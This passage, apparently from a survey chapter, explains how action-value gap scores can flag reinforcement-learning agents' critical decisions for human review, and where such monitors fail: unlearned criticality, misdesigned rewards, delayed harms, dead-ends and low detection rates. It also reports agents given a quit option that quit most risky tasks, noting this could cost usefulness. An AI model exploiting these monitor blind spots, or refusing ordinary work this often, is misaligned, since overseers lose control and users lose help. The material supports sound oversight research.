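The quality of the gap can also decline while the agent's performance holds steady. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tracked the variance of a DQN agent's action values throughout training. They compared a schedule that reduced the share of random actions along a fixed exponential curve with one that reduced it only when average reward improved.

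Their first test adapted Karino and colleagues' cliff maze, which has a single passage through the cliffs. The passage was 0.3 units high and each step covered 0.5 units, so a step up or down inside it took the agent into a cliff. An agent lost 1 point for falling, which ended the attempt, and earned 10 for reaching the goal. The researchers trained five agents on each schedule for 2,000 attempts and saved a copy of each agent every 100 attempts.

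Both groups earned similar rewards, which levelled off after about 1,200 attempts. They also visited the passage a similar number of times, about 5,700 on the fixed schedule and 6,000 on the adaptive one. But the high scores around the passage faded during training on the fixed schedule, while they remained on the adaptive one. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues call the fading "unlearning" criticality.

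They then trained five agents per schedule on simulated highway driving and scored them in four hand-made situations where other vehicles left few safe moves. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose for about the first 1,000 attempts and then fell in all four situations, even though the agents' driving continued to improve. On the adaptive schedule, it held up in three situations, though it varied widely between agents in one of them. In the fourth, it fell after about 1,500 attempts. Final rewards were again similar across the schedules.

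Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues hypothesize that an agent needs varied experience in critical states as well as frequent visits to them, but the maze results don't fit this well. The agents that unlearned the danger had tried the four moves in the passage more evenly and were still choosing the fatal ones until about attempt 750, while those that retained it mostly moved left and right. The researchers conclude that the variety has to be "targeted", but they didn't test that separately. Another possible cause of the unlearning is the kind of forgetting that Lipton and colleagues describe.

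The study is also small, and it didn't measure the true stakes. The published maze maps cover one agent per schedule and use rescaled scores, so they show where scores were high relative to the rest of the maze but not how large they were. On the highway, part of the fall could be correct, since a better driver can recover from more mistakes. Part of the earlier peak could also have been noise, and the researchers warn that high variance may reflect uncertainty. Neither possibility explains the maze passage well, because a wrong step there remained fatal however skilled the agent became. The maze result shows that a good final score doesn't guarantee a usable gap.

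### Checking the estimates

The simplest check groups decisions by predicted value and compares each group's predictions with what happened. This is easiest when the only reward is 1 for success at the end, with no discount, because the action value is then the chance of success. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses this link between calibration and value to build success predictors for robots. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) applied the check to models that predict whether camera-guided systems, including two simulated cars, will stay safe. Predictions above one half were commonly overconfident, and recalibration consistently reduced the error. Both checks leave out the actions that the agent rejected. To learn the true results of those actions, someone has to force the agent to take them in a simulator.

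An ensemble of critics trained separately on the same task can give some warning that a gap is unreliable, without a simulator. Each critic gives its own gap, and the spread of these gaps serves as a rough interval. Suppose five critics give gaps of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 in one state and 1, 3, 8, 14 and 24 in another. Both sets average 10, but only the first is much evidence of high stakes. Apart from checking gaps, robots can use this disagreement to decide when to ask for help.

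The size of the gap depends on how the critics' values are combined. If five critics score ten equally good actions with independent errors of σ = 1, the gaps between each critic's highest and lowest values average 3.08. Averaging the critics' values for each action before taking the gap reduces it to about 1.38. Both methods would give a result near 20 for a real gap of 20, so a large difference between their results points to noise.

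A stricter test uses van Hasselt and colleagues' idea of separating choice from valuation. One critic picks the best and worst actions, and a second critic supplies the values to subtract. If the actions are equally good and the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the measured gap is zero on average. If the actions differ, the test tends to underestimate the gap slightly, because the first critic sometimes picks the wrong pair.

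The spread should reflect uncertainty that more training can reduce, and leave out the randomness of the task, which training can't reduce. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, separate the two for a car at an intersection. They train several critics on different parts of the data and use the disagreement between them to measure the reducible uncertainty. They measure randomness, such as that from traffic hidden from view, by the combined range of outcomes that the critics predict.

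Ensembles are more reliable for ranking cases by uncertainty than for measuring how uncertain each case is. *UNIQ* (2026) cites earlier work in which disagreement was low on familiar data and high on unfamiliar data, but it notes that the scale varies with the task and has to be adjusted. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied an ensemble that predicts how a robot will move. Making its members fully independent roughly halved its overconfidence, but its prediction intervals at 100 steps ahead were still about five times too narrow, containing the true result 15% of the time instead of the intended 68%. One theoretical reason, given in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), is that when the data don't determine the answer, disagreement depends on the size of the networks' random starting weights.

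Even the ordering can fail for actions that the agent seldom takes. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among models that predict the results of actions correlated with their actual error at 0.68 when the actions came from the task policy, but at only 0.03 when the actions were random. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found in an artificial test that an ensemble underestimated its uncertainty in the spaces between clusters of training data. These tests did not examine gaps directly. But the lowest value in a gap often belongs to an action with little data, so a narrow interval around that value is weak evidence that the gap is right.

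Counting how often the agent has tried each action is a useful second check. Each action needs its own count, since total visits to the passage barely differed between the two groups of maze agents. If states never repeat exactly, a developer can count within groups of similar states. The counts should also show how many trials are still in the replay buffer, because the network's estimates may no longer reflect the rest. If a large gap depends on an action with three old trials, it is worth testing in the simulator before anyone relies on it.

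Developers can detect unlearning by keeping a fixed set of known dangerous states and ordinary ones, and scoring both with every saved copy of the agent. Comparing the two sets is more informative than looking at the raw scores, whose scale can change during training. If the dangerous states stop scoring higher than the ordinary ones while the reward stays level, the developer should check whether the agent has become better at recovering from mistakes or its values no longer reflect their consequences. In the second case, an earlier copy may give better gaps, although its values will describe an earlier policy.

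## When accurate values still miss the danger

Even if every action value is exact, the gap can be close to zero in a dangerous state. The reward may leave out the harm, or the harm may come only after several mistakes or a long delay. Every action may already be equally bad, or the safe action may be missing from the list of actions.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes an indoor robot that breaks a vase because its reward covers only the trip to its goal. Suppose the robot can take either of two ten-move routes, one of which has a vase in the way, and each move has a reward of −1. Both routes are worth −10, so the gap is zero. If the reward included the paper's penalty of 10 for breaking a vase on a hard floor, the values would be −20 and −10, and the gap would be 10. If the clear route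 were one move longer, the original reward would favor breaking the vase.

A reward function can also include a harm but give it too little weight. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten published reward functions for self-driving cars. Of the nine that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which each of the nine would score driving and staying parked equally. Even the strictest would accept a crash rate 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Exact action values based on such rewards can greatly understate the gap just before a crash.

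Developers can look for these faults before training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward's ranking of outcomes with a person's. If there are no ties, their coefficient is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, divided by the total. In their driving example, a safe drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, and most people would rank them in the same order. But a car that crashes on one drive in ten earns 4 on average, and driving scores higher than parking until the crash rate reaches one in six. Someone who would rather leave that car parked ranks one of the six pairs these four options form differently from the reward, so the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.67.

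In one study, 11 practitioners chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient. But the coefficient can only reveal harms that appear in the outcomes people rank.

A monitor can also estimate harm separately, without changing the agent's reward. *SEVI* (2026) trains a robot's critic to estimate the discounted probability of breaking a safety constraint after each action. It uses this estimate to replace risky actions with recovery behavior, but a monitor could use it to flag states where the probability differs widely between actions. Training the critic requires demonstrations of failures and recoveries, and someone must specify what counts as a violation, for example by setting force limits or marking forbidden areas.

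Anand and Saisubramanian learn a penalty from people, who approve, correct or demonstrate actions. They simulated these people and assumed their answers were immediate and accurate. Acting on the penalty also makes the robot less efficient at its task. In a navigation task where the robot couldn't avoid all damage, the average cost of a trip was 36 for a robot that ignored the damage, 49 for one that had learned the penalty and 51 for one that knew it exactly. A team that used the penalty only to choose decisions for review would avoid the extra travel but still need people's answers.

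### Mistakes that do harm only when repeated

An action value scores a single action, assuming that the agent follows its policy afterward. Suppose a robot works five steps from a ledge. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 in total, and the robot normally walks straight back to its place if it strays.

| Wrong steps already taken | Value of acting correctly | Value of another wrong step | Gap |
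|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −100 | 96 |

If reviewers check every gap above 10, they see this robot only when its next wrong step would be fatal.

The small gaps would be reasonable if wrong steps were rare and independent. If each step had a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of five wrong steps in a row would be one in ten billion. But a blinded camera could cause the same mistake at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* observes that robots' safety failures typically develop over several steps, as the policy enters unfamiliar states. Recalculating the values for the faulty policy wouldn't help. If the robot will keep walking towards the ledge whatever it does now, standing still for one step only delays the fall, so the gap is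 close to zero.

Gaps also shrink when an agent makes decisions more often. If a car chooses its steering 10 times a second, a wrong choice lasts a tenth of a second, but at 50 choices a second it lasts only a fiftieth. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) prove in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that in smoothly changing environments, the effect of one action on total reward shrinks in proportion to the length of the time step. A gap of 5 at 10 choices a second would become about 1 at 50, although the road is just as dangerous.

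Tallec and colleagues correct for this by dividing the value gaps by the length of the time step, and *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) uses a similar rate. This makes fast and slow agents easier to compare, but it doesn't change how one agent's states rank, because it divides all their gaps by the same number. The robot's first step towards the ledge would rank no higher than before.

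*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, a tool that shows people the results of actions an agent didn't take. On a simulated highway, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action once and then lets it drive normally for seven steps. When the researchers picked states by differences in action values, the agents were strongly inclined to recover by returning to their original path, so videos of the two paths were almost identical. The researchers instead compared the values of the states the two paths reached at the end.

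They note that the effect depends on the task, since in some tasks the agent can't recover from a mistake. If the values were exact, a large gap would mean a real loss even when the agent later recovered, so estimation noise may explain some of these cases. In others, the agent may have lost some reward during the detour without lasting harm. Either way, a large gap didn't reliably identify decisions that changed where the car ended up.

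Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing several alternative actions in a row. This would reveal the danger of the ledge from the start, because five wrong steps lead to a loss of 100. But with five actions available at each step, there are 3,125 possible five-step sequences, and the monitor needs a simulator to test them. Even COViz's single deviation requires 560 extra simulated steps for an 80-step run.

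Testing random sequences of actions avoids having to test every combination. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces several actions with random ones and repeats the trial until the estimated loss is precise enough. Random actions can still understate the danger from a persistent fault. If the robot near the ledge has two actions to choose from, five random choices are all wrong in only about one trial in 32, so the fall adds about 3 to the average loss. Repeating one plausible mistake takes less computation and would reveal the full loss, but someone has to choose which mistake to repeat.

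A search can also work backwards from a failure. *ACTER* (2024) looks for changes to the agent's last few actions that would have avoided the failure. The result can show how early a reviewer needed to step in, but the failure must already have happened, at least in simulation.

### Harm that arrives late

Suppose one action causes a loss of 100 points 200 steps later and another avoids it, and the two are otherwise equal. The gap between their values is 13.4 with a discount factor γ of 0.99, but only 0.0035 with a γ of 0.95. At 0.95, a mistake that immediately loses 1 point would have a gap about 285 times as large.

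Tallec and colleagues give a rule of thumb that an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, where γ is the discount factor. This horizon is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 20 when it is 0.95. The same γ therefore covers less time if the agent acts more often. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is about 10 seconds at 10 actions a second and 2 seconds at 50. The faster agent needs a γ of about 0.998 to keep the 10-second horizon.

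Raising γ to 0.999 would increase the gap for the distant loss to 81.9. But Knox and colleagues note that researchers usually discount rewards to help the agent learn, even in tasks where the final score shouldn't depend on when a reward arrives. A longer horizon can make training harder, and small errors can accumulate over more steps. In the calibration bound of van der Laan and Kallus, the factor 1/(1 − γ) would rise from 100 to 1,000. A team could keep the agent's discount and train a separate critic with a longer horizon for review, but this would require a second round of training.

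A separate harm estimate doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *SEVI*'s risk values, for example, are also discounted. The receding-horizon critic instead predicts whether a robot will avoid failure for a fixed number of steps. Failures late in that window count as much as early ones, but a 100-step window would miss a failure at step 200.

### Positions that are already lost

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, call a state a dead-end if it will lead to a bad outcome whatever anyone does next. They studied intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treated death as the bad outcome. Their harm value for a treatment is minus the lowest probability of death that could follow it, assuming the best possible care afterwards. They prove that a state is a dead-end exactly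 when every treatment has a harm value of −1. With three treatments, the values might be:

| Patient's state | Harm values | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Out of danger | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One step from a dead-end | −0.2, −0.9, −1 | 0.8 |
| Dead-end | −1, −1, −1 | 0 |

The action-value gap is the same for a patient who is out of danger as for one who is beyond help. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the states next to a dead end may be the most important to flag, because they may offer the last chance to prevent failure.

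A monitor can distinguish the two zero-gap cases by checking the level of the values as well as the gap. Fatemi and colleagues took the median harm value of 25 possible treatments and a similar median for the chance of recovery, and raised a red flag when these passed set thresholds. In hospital records held out of training, 32.6% of patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The flags are evidence of high risk, but they don't prove that a patient was beyond help, because the records can't show whether a different treatment would have saved the patients who died.

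Reviewers need a warning while they can still change the outcome. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) obtained earlier warnings by averaging only the worst outcomes of each treatment. If a treatment leads to death 5% of the time, its average harm value is −0.05, but the average over the worst 10% of outcomes is −0.5. This method raised flags 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. It ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor with probability 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original.

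Earlier warnings come with more false alarms. The new method also flagged survivors earlier, by a similar margin, and users have to choose how cautious it should be. Much of the gain in ranking didn't depend on the worst-outcome calculation. Adding only the conservative penalty of Kumar and colleagues to the original method raised its score from 0.66 to 0.77. That penalty can distort action-value gaps, but here it improved an estimate of overall risk.

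Reviewers can use failure risk and the action-value gap together. If both are high, a different action may still prevent the failure. If only the risk is high, the agent may have no action that would help, but a person may have other options, such as warning bystanders or cutting the power.

### A safe action missing from the list

Suppose someone asks a software agent to give Alice Smith access to a building, and the agent finds two people with that name and can't tell which one is meant. Choosing the right person loses nothing, and choosing the wrong one loses 100. Both actions have an expected value of −50, so the gap is zero. If the agent could ask for clarification and lose 1 by doing so, the gap would be 49.

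Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* to argue that agents need a way to stop. They gave 12 language models the option to quit in 144 simulated tasks with ambiguous instructions and risky tools. Simply offering the option raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling the models to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised the score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

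The small average drop in usefulness comes from tasks designed to be risky, and another language model assigned the scores. Under the stricter instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. An agent that quit this often in ordinary work could be much less useful. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the same instructions, and its safety score fell slightly.

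To compute a gap score, the monitor also needs a value for the new action. That value depends on how quickly and how well people answer, and an agent trained without the option to ask has no experience of either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard learning assumptions, an agent can learn from a mentor in an environment with irreversible mistakes while both its total loss relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, 10,000 steps might need 100 questions and a million steps might need 1,000.

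### Absurd actions and human judgments of danger

A longer action list can also make the gap misleadingly large, as the swerve on the empty road did. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* describes a car that follows another at a safe distance, with vehicles on both sides. Suppose keeping its speed is worth 10, braking is worth 8, and accelerating or changing lanes would cause a crash worth −90. The gap is 100, but if the car chooses an action that causes a crash only once in a million decisions, those actions add just 0.0001 to the expected loss.

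The monitor could ignore actions that the agent is very unlikely to take, which would reduce the gap here to 2. Amitai and colleagues use the second-best action in COViz partly because they consider it the most likely alternative. But a monitor that ignores unlikely actions would miss a crash caused by a faulty sensor or actuator if the fault didn't show up in the agent's action probabilities.

*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* argues that a definition of criticality should include what an outside observer can see, as well as the car's own action values. For example, an observer would recognize the danger in an imminent collision even though the gap between those values is small. The paper's classifier therefore learns from scenes that people have labelled as dangerous or not, and its inputs include the actions of nearby vehicles as well as the car's own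 observations and actions.

The paper tested this idea in a search for crashes on a simulated three-lane highway. A program controlled the eight vehicles closest to the car being tested and tried to make it fail. One version of the search rewarded the program based on the distance between the car and the vehicle ahead, and another used the best action value minus the average action value. The action-value version found crashes that followed only slightly more unsafe driving than those the distance version found, as judged by a formal set of safety rules.

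The version that used human labels, which relied more on distance where the classifier was uncertain, did better. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe steps before a crash rose from 21% with the distance score to 32% with the labels. The experiment measured how well each score guided a search for bad driving, so it is only indirect evidence about which live decisions a person should review.

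People also have to label enough scenes, and they can label only the dangers they recognize. In some dangerous scenes, there may be no action that can help. Requiring both a dangerous label and a large gap would exclude the boxed-in car, the car that can no longer avoid a collision, and the robot about to break the vase, because the robot's task values are equal. Flagging a state when either signal is high would include the robot if people had labelled broken vases as harmful, but it would give reviewers more decisions to check.

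## Testing the score against simulated mistakes

When an agent works in a simulator, people can measure directly how much a decision matters by saving the simulator's state, making the agent act badly for a few steps and seeing how much reward it loses. Grushin and colleagues run this test and compare the measured losses with a gap score that a monitor can compute instantly. They use the comparison to translate the score into the number of mistakes the agent can make without losing too much reward.

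Earlier researchers usually disturbed an agent at the moments with the highest scores and checked whether its performance fell. This test can reveal high scores at harmless moments, but it misses dangerous moments with low scores because the researchers didn't disturb the agent then.

### Measuring what a mistake costs

True criticality at time t is the expected drop in total discounted reward when random actions replace the agent's next n actions:

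true criticality(t, n) = expected reward under the agent's policy − expected reward with n random actions first

After the random actions, the agent returns to its policy. Each random action is equally likely to be any available action, including the one the agent would have chosen, so with six actions about one replacement in six changes nothing. If n is 1 and the agent always takes the best action, true criticality equals best minus average, calculated from true values instead of estimates. A larger n also captures some of the harm that only repeated mistakes can cause.

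Grushin and colleagues decided against substituting the action the agent values least, because an agent can be wrong about which action is worst, and the test would then understate the loss. They also rejected variance, because it can be higher in a state where a random action loses less on average.

Nobody can try every sequence of random actions, because six possible actions over 16 steps give about 2.8 trillion sequences. Grushin and colleagues run the game once from the saved state with the agent's own actions, then at least ten times with different random ones, and average the difference. They add runs until the estimate is within 0.2 of the true figure with 95% confidence. This takes about 100 runs if the difference has a standard deviation of 1, and nearly 900 if the standard deviation is 3. Each run stops after 459 steps, when a discount factor of 0.99 has cut a reward's weight to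 1%.

Testing one moment with six values of n therefore takes about 27,500 simulated steps even with the minimum number of runs. Collecting all the data took around a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The simulator must also be able to restore a saved state or repeat a game exactly from the start. A monitor can't run this test during a live decision, so it still needs the score, which takes little compute.

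### Turning losses into safety margins

The tests used the Atari games Pong and Beamrider, in which the player pilots a ship and tries to destroy enemy ships. Each game had two agents, one trained with APE-X and the other with A3C. APE-X learns action values, so the score for a decision was the highest action value minus the lowest. A3C learns action probabilities, so the score was the largest log-probability minus the smallest. The Pong agents were nearly perfect, but the Beamrider agents reached only an intermediate level, at about 7,000 points a game.

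For each combination of game and agent, Grushin and colleagues collected 1,000 data points, each from a separate playthrough. Each data point paired the score at one moment with the true criticality at that moment for n of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They picked 500 of the moments at random. Most moments have low scores, so a purely random sample would contain few high ones, and they chose the other 500 to cover the range of scores more evenly.

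They then smoothed the data and found the 95th percentile of the loss for each score and each n, which is the level that 95% of the losses fall below. The safety margin is the largest n for which this level, and the level for every smaller n tested, stays within a limit the user chooses. The figures below are invented.

| Random actions (n) | 95th percentile of loss at a score of 2 | 95th percentile of loss at a score of 6 |
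|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

With a limit of 0.5, the safety margin is two bad moves at the lower score and zero at the higher one. With a limit of 1, the margins are four and two. An operator can understand a number of bad moves much more easily than a gap in log-probabilities.

However, the 95% refers to moments, and the true criticality of each moment is an average over many random sequences. If one sequence in 20 loses 10 points and the others lose nothing, true criticality is 0.5. The moment then falls within a limit of 0.5, even though an unlucky sequence would lose 10 points. An operator who fears rare disasters should also look at the spread of the individual runs.

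### How well the percentiles held

To check the percentiles, Grushin and colleagues calculated them from 800 of the data points, after some trimming, and tested them on the other 200. Their percentile error is 0.95 minus the share of test points whose loss stayed below the predicted level. Across all the combinations and values of n, it ranged from −0.05 to +0.02. At worst, 93% of losses stayed below a level meant to cover 95%. With only 200 test points, that shortfall could easily be chance. Where the error was −0.05, every loss stayed below the level, so those margins were stricter than necessary.

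This is good agreement, but it is an average over all the scores in the test, and half the test points came from random moments, when scores are mostly low. The researchers roughly estimate that the percentile at any one score is based on the equivalent of only 35 to 51 data points, and that the true coverage there could be 8 to 10 percentage points below the intended 95%. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier summary of the same work, suggests that users who worry about missed dangers could choose 99% instead. But with about 40 points at each score, a 99th percentile would depend largely on the worst loss.

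The trimming removed the 5% of data points with the highest scores because they were sparse and noisy. Half the data came from moments chosen to cover the high scores, so the cut-off is probably well above the score that marks the top 5% of ordinary decisions. But a reviewer would look first at the decisions above the cut-off, and the calibration has no data on them.

In Pong, a higher score didn't always mean a larger loss. For the A3C agent, the network seemed to underestimate the importance of moments that scored between 4 and 8. For the APE-X agent, 32 random actions usually did less harm than 16 at the same score. Random actions could leave this agent "confused" long enough to lose a second point after they ended. In some cases, this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

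When the 95th percentile dips as the score rises, Grushin and colleagues raise it to the highest value found at any lower score. This keeps the margins cautious, but it can't put the moments in the right order. If moments that score 5 are more dangerous than those that score 9, both get the same margin after the correction, and a reviewer who starts with the highest scores sees the less dangerous ones first. Converting the score to a safety margin gives it more useful units but doesn't improve how it ranks decisions.

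### Warnings before a loss

Reviewers also need to know whether the score rises before the agent's own failures. Grushin and colleagues examined 100 games of Beamrider and calculated the safety margin shortly before the agent's ship was destroyed. They left out Pong because the agents rarely lost a point. The table shows the average margins.

| Agent | Limit on loss | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | All steps |
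|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |

The A3C agent's margins were well below average at all three moments, but the APE-X agent's gave almost no warning four steps ahead. In the usual Atari set-up, an agent acts about 15 times a second, so even four steps last only about a quarter of a second. That is too short for a person to understand the screen, let alone take the controls.

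At a limit of 0.5, the APE-X agent had a margin of 0 one step before every loss, but it probably had the same margin at many other times. Its margins over whole games averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.86. If the margins only took the values 0, 1, 2 and 4, then between 21% and 39% of all steps must have had a margin of 0, and an alarm set to go off at a margin of 0 would be on for at least a fifth of the game.

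The results may also rest on less evidence than 100 games would suggest, because the games may have ended in very similar ways. The APE-X agent's margin one step before the end was identical in every game, and so was the A3C agent's margin two steps before the end. The calibration data also left out the last 32 steps of each game, so these steps did not contribute to the margins.

### Could reviewing 5% of decisions prevent half the losses?

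A stricter alarm would flag only the top 5% of scores. Just before the ship was destroyed, the A3C agent's score was in this top 5% in 47% of cases, and the APE-X agent's was in 22%. Grushin and colleagues conclude from the higher figure that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of an agent's losses.

The experiment doesn't show how many losses review would prevent, because no human intervened. The 47% is a detection rate, and it would equal the share of losses prevented only if the reviewer rescued the ship in every flagged case. One step before the ship is destroyed, there may be no action that saves it. If a reviewer could rescue the ship in half the flagged cases, the share of losses prevented would be 23.5% for the A3C agent and 11% for the APE-X agent.

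The detection rate also leaves out how many flags a reviewer must check to find one loss. That depends on how common losses are:

share of flags that precede a loss = detection rate × share of decisions that precede a loss ÷ share of decisions flagged

Suppose that 1 decision in 1,000 immediately precedes a loss. Out of 100,000 decisions, 100 do so, and the monitor flags 5,000.

| Method of flagging 5% | Losses detected | Flags per detected loss |
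|---|---|---|
| A3C score | 47 | 106 |
| APE-X score | 22 | 227 |
| Random choice | 5 | 1,000 |

The A3C score is simple to calculate and over nine times as good as random choice, but the reviewer would still get 105 other flags for each one that immediately precedes a loss. If losses were ten times rarer and the detection rate stayed the same, only 1 flag in 1,064 would immediately precede one. Some of the other flags may mark important decisions that the agent made well, and several in a row may belong to one incident, but the reviewer would have to look at them to find out.

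### When the agent is already failing

True criticality is low when the agent's next action will destroy its ship, because random actions can hardly do worse. It can even be negative. For example, if the agent's choice is certain to lose 10 points and random actions lose them only half the time, true criticality is −5. A perfect estimate of true criticality would therefore be low at the moments when overruling the agent would help most. It would also be close to zero in positions that are already lost.

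Grushin and colleagues reply that the score is typically still high when the agent makes such a mistake. The agent learned its policy from many similar situations. In most of them, its usual action was right and a wrong one had serious consequences. When the usual action happens to be wrong, the score still reflects those other situations. They accept that this could be called a false positive, since the score is high and true criticality is low, but regard it as useful for oversight. They suggest that a better definition of true criticality might avoid the confusion.

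The reply is plausible, and 47% and 22% are both well above the 5% expected by chance. But it applies only when a failure resembles situations that the agent usually handles well. The score was outside the top 5% before 53% of the A3C agent's losses and 78% of the APE-X agent's. The reply also means that agreement with true criticality is not enough to recommend a score to reviewers, because a score could match true criticality perfectly and still miss every mistake the agent makes on its own.

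In a simulator, testers can measure the agent's mistakes as true regret. They try each alternative action from a saved state, let the agent continue, and subtract the result of the agent's own choice from the best result. They should then estimate the best action's value again with new runs, because the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the action's true value.

Clifford and colleagues ran a similar test in LunarLander and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm. At each step of a recorded run, they forbade the agent's original action, forced a different one and let the agent carry on. When they chose the run by its action-value gaps alone, some of the forced actions led to better outcomes than the originals. The agent had apparently made mistakes at those steps, even though the run was full of large gaps.

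### Later tests of other scores

Several later studies test other scores with similar measurements, although they don't repeat the Atari experiments. *DiVeR* saved 500 states from simulated kitchen tasks. From each state, it tried several actions proposed by the robot's policy and estimated each one's chance of success. It measured the stakes as the best action's chance of success minus the average. This avoids part of the problem with true criticality, because the stakes can be high even when the agent is likely to choose badly, but they are still zero if every proposed action fails.

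*DiVeR*'s quick-to-compute score, based on differences among the policy's internal representations of the actions, had a rank correlation of 0.49 with these measured stakes. That may be enough for its original purpose of giving some training examples more weight, but it is weak for choosing decisions to review. If scores and stakes were both normally distributed, the states with the top 5% of scores would include only about a quarter of those with the top 5% of stakes.

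*CARL* found that trying different actions had almost no effect on the reward in over half of the states it tested. It uses entropy as a score because entropy takes little compute. The effect size it reports for entropy implies that a random critical state would have higher entropy than a random uncritical one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*RICE* (2024) describes StateMask, an older method that doesn't use a gap score. StateMask trains a second network to decide at each step whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. The network learns to make replacements that leave the final reward unchanged, so the important steps are those where it keeps the agent's action.

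Ciftci and colleagues ran their test of disturbed robot arms on three tasks besides cube stacking and got similar results. At high-scoring steps, harmful deviations reduced success by 13 to 20 percentage points, while random errors reduced it by at most 3. They also repeated the test with a critic saved halfway through training. On three of the four tasks, the high-scoring steps were no more vulnerable than random ones, with drops of 1 to 5 points. On the fourth, success dropped by 23 points, slightly more than with the finished critic. A successful test of one critic is therefore weak evidence about an earlier or later version.

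### Looking for dangers among the low scores

Even a small error rate among low scores can matter, because there are so many of them. Suppose a monitor flags 5,000 of 100,000 decisions, and 10% of the flagged decisions have high stakes, compared with 1% of the rest. The monitor then flags 500 high-stakes decisions and misses 950, or about two thirds of the total.

The 500 random moments in the Atari study help detect such misses when they are common, but are less useful when they are rare. If 1 low-scoring moment in 1,000 has high stakes, there is a 61% chance that 500 random ones will include none. When testers find no high-stakes moments in a random sample of N, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/N. For 500 moments, this limit is 0.6%, so up to about 570 of 95,000 unflagged decisions could still have high stakes. Showing that the rate is below 1 in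 10,000 would take about 30,000 moments.

Testers can find more misses for the same effort by sampling more heavily from low-scoring states that look suspicious for another reason, such as unfamiliarity or disagreement among critics. To estimate the overall rate, they then have to weight each state by the inverse of its chance of being picked. They should still draw part of the sample at random, since that is the only way to find dangers that none of their signals can detect.

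### A validation checklist

Before a team relies on a gap score, it should do the following:

1. Define the harm in units that reviewers understand, and measure it separately if the agent's reward leaves it out.
2. Replay saved states with random actions for several values of n. Then repeat the test with mistakes that the agent is likely to make, including one that persists for many steps.
3. Measure true regret as well as true criticality, so that the test covers decisions the agent gets wrong.
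4. Sample low-scoring states at random, and report the upper limit on missed dangers even if the sample contains none.
5. Keep the highest scores in the test. If there are too few to give a stable result, collect more.
6. Test the percentiles on new games, and report the results separately for low, middle and high scores.
7. Record the score over a long period before each real failure, and compare the length of the warning with the time a person needs to respond. Then let a person, or a better agent, take over when the flag appears, and count how many failures this prevents.
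8. Report the number of flags per detected failure, using the failure rate expected in real use.
9. Compare the score with random selection of the same number of decisions. Also compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does for language-model agents, because a monitor may only have learned which tasks are hard.
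10. Repeat the tests after any change to the agent, the critic or the reward, and after further training, because of the unlearning that Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues found. If the agent will leave the simulator, repeat as much of the testing as is safe in the real setting.

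## Choosing which states to ask about during training

Checking a live decision helps only with that decision, while an answer given during training can change what the agent does in every similar state it meets later. The most useful training questions therefore aren't always about the decisions with the most at stake. In active learning, the learner, or a program acting for it, picks the questions whose answers should teach it the most.

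### When an answer is worth having

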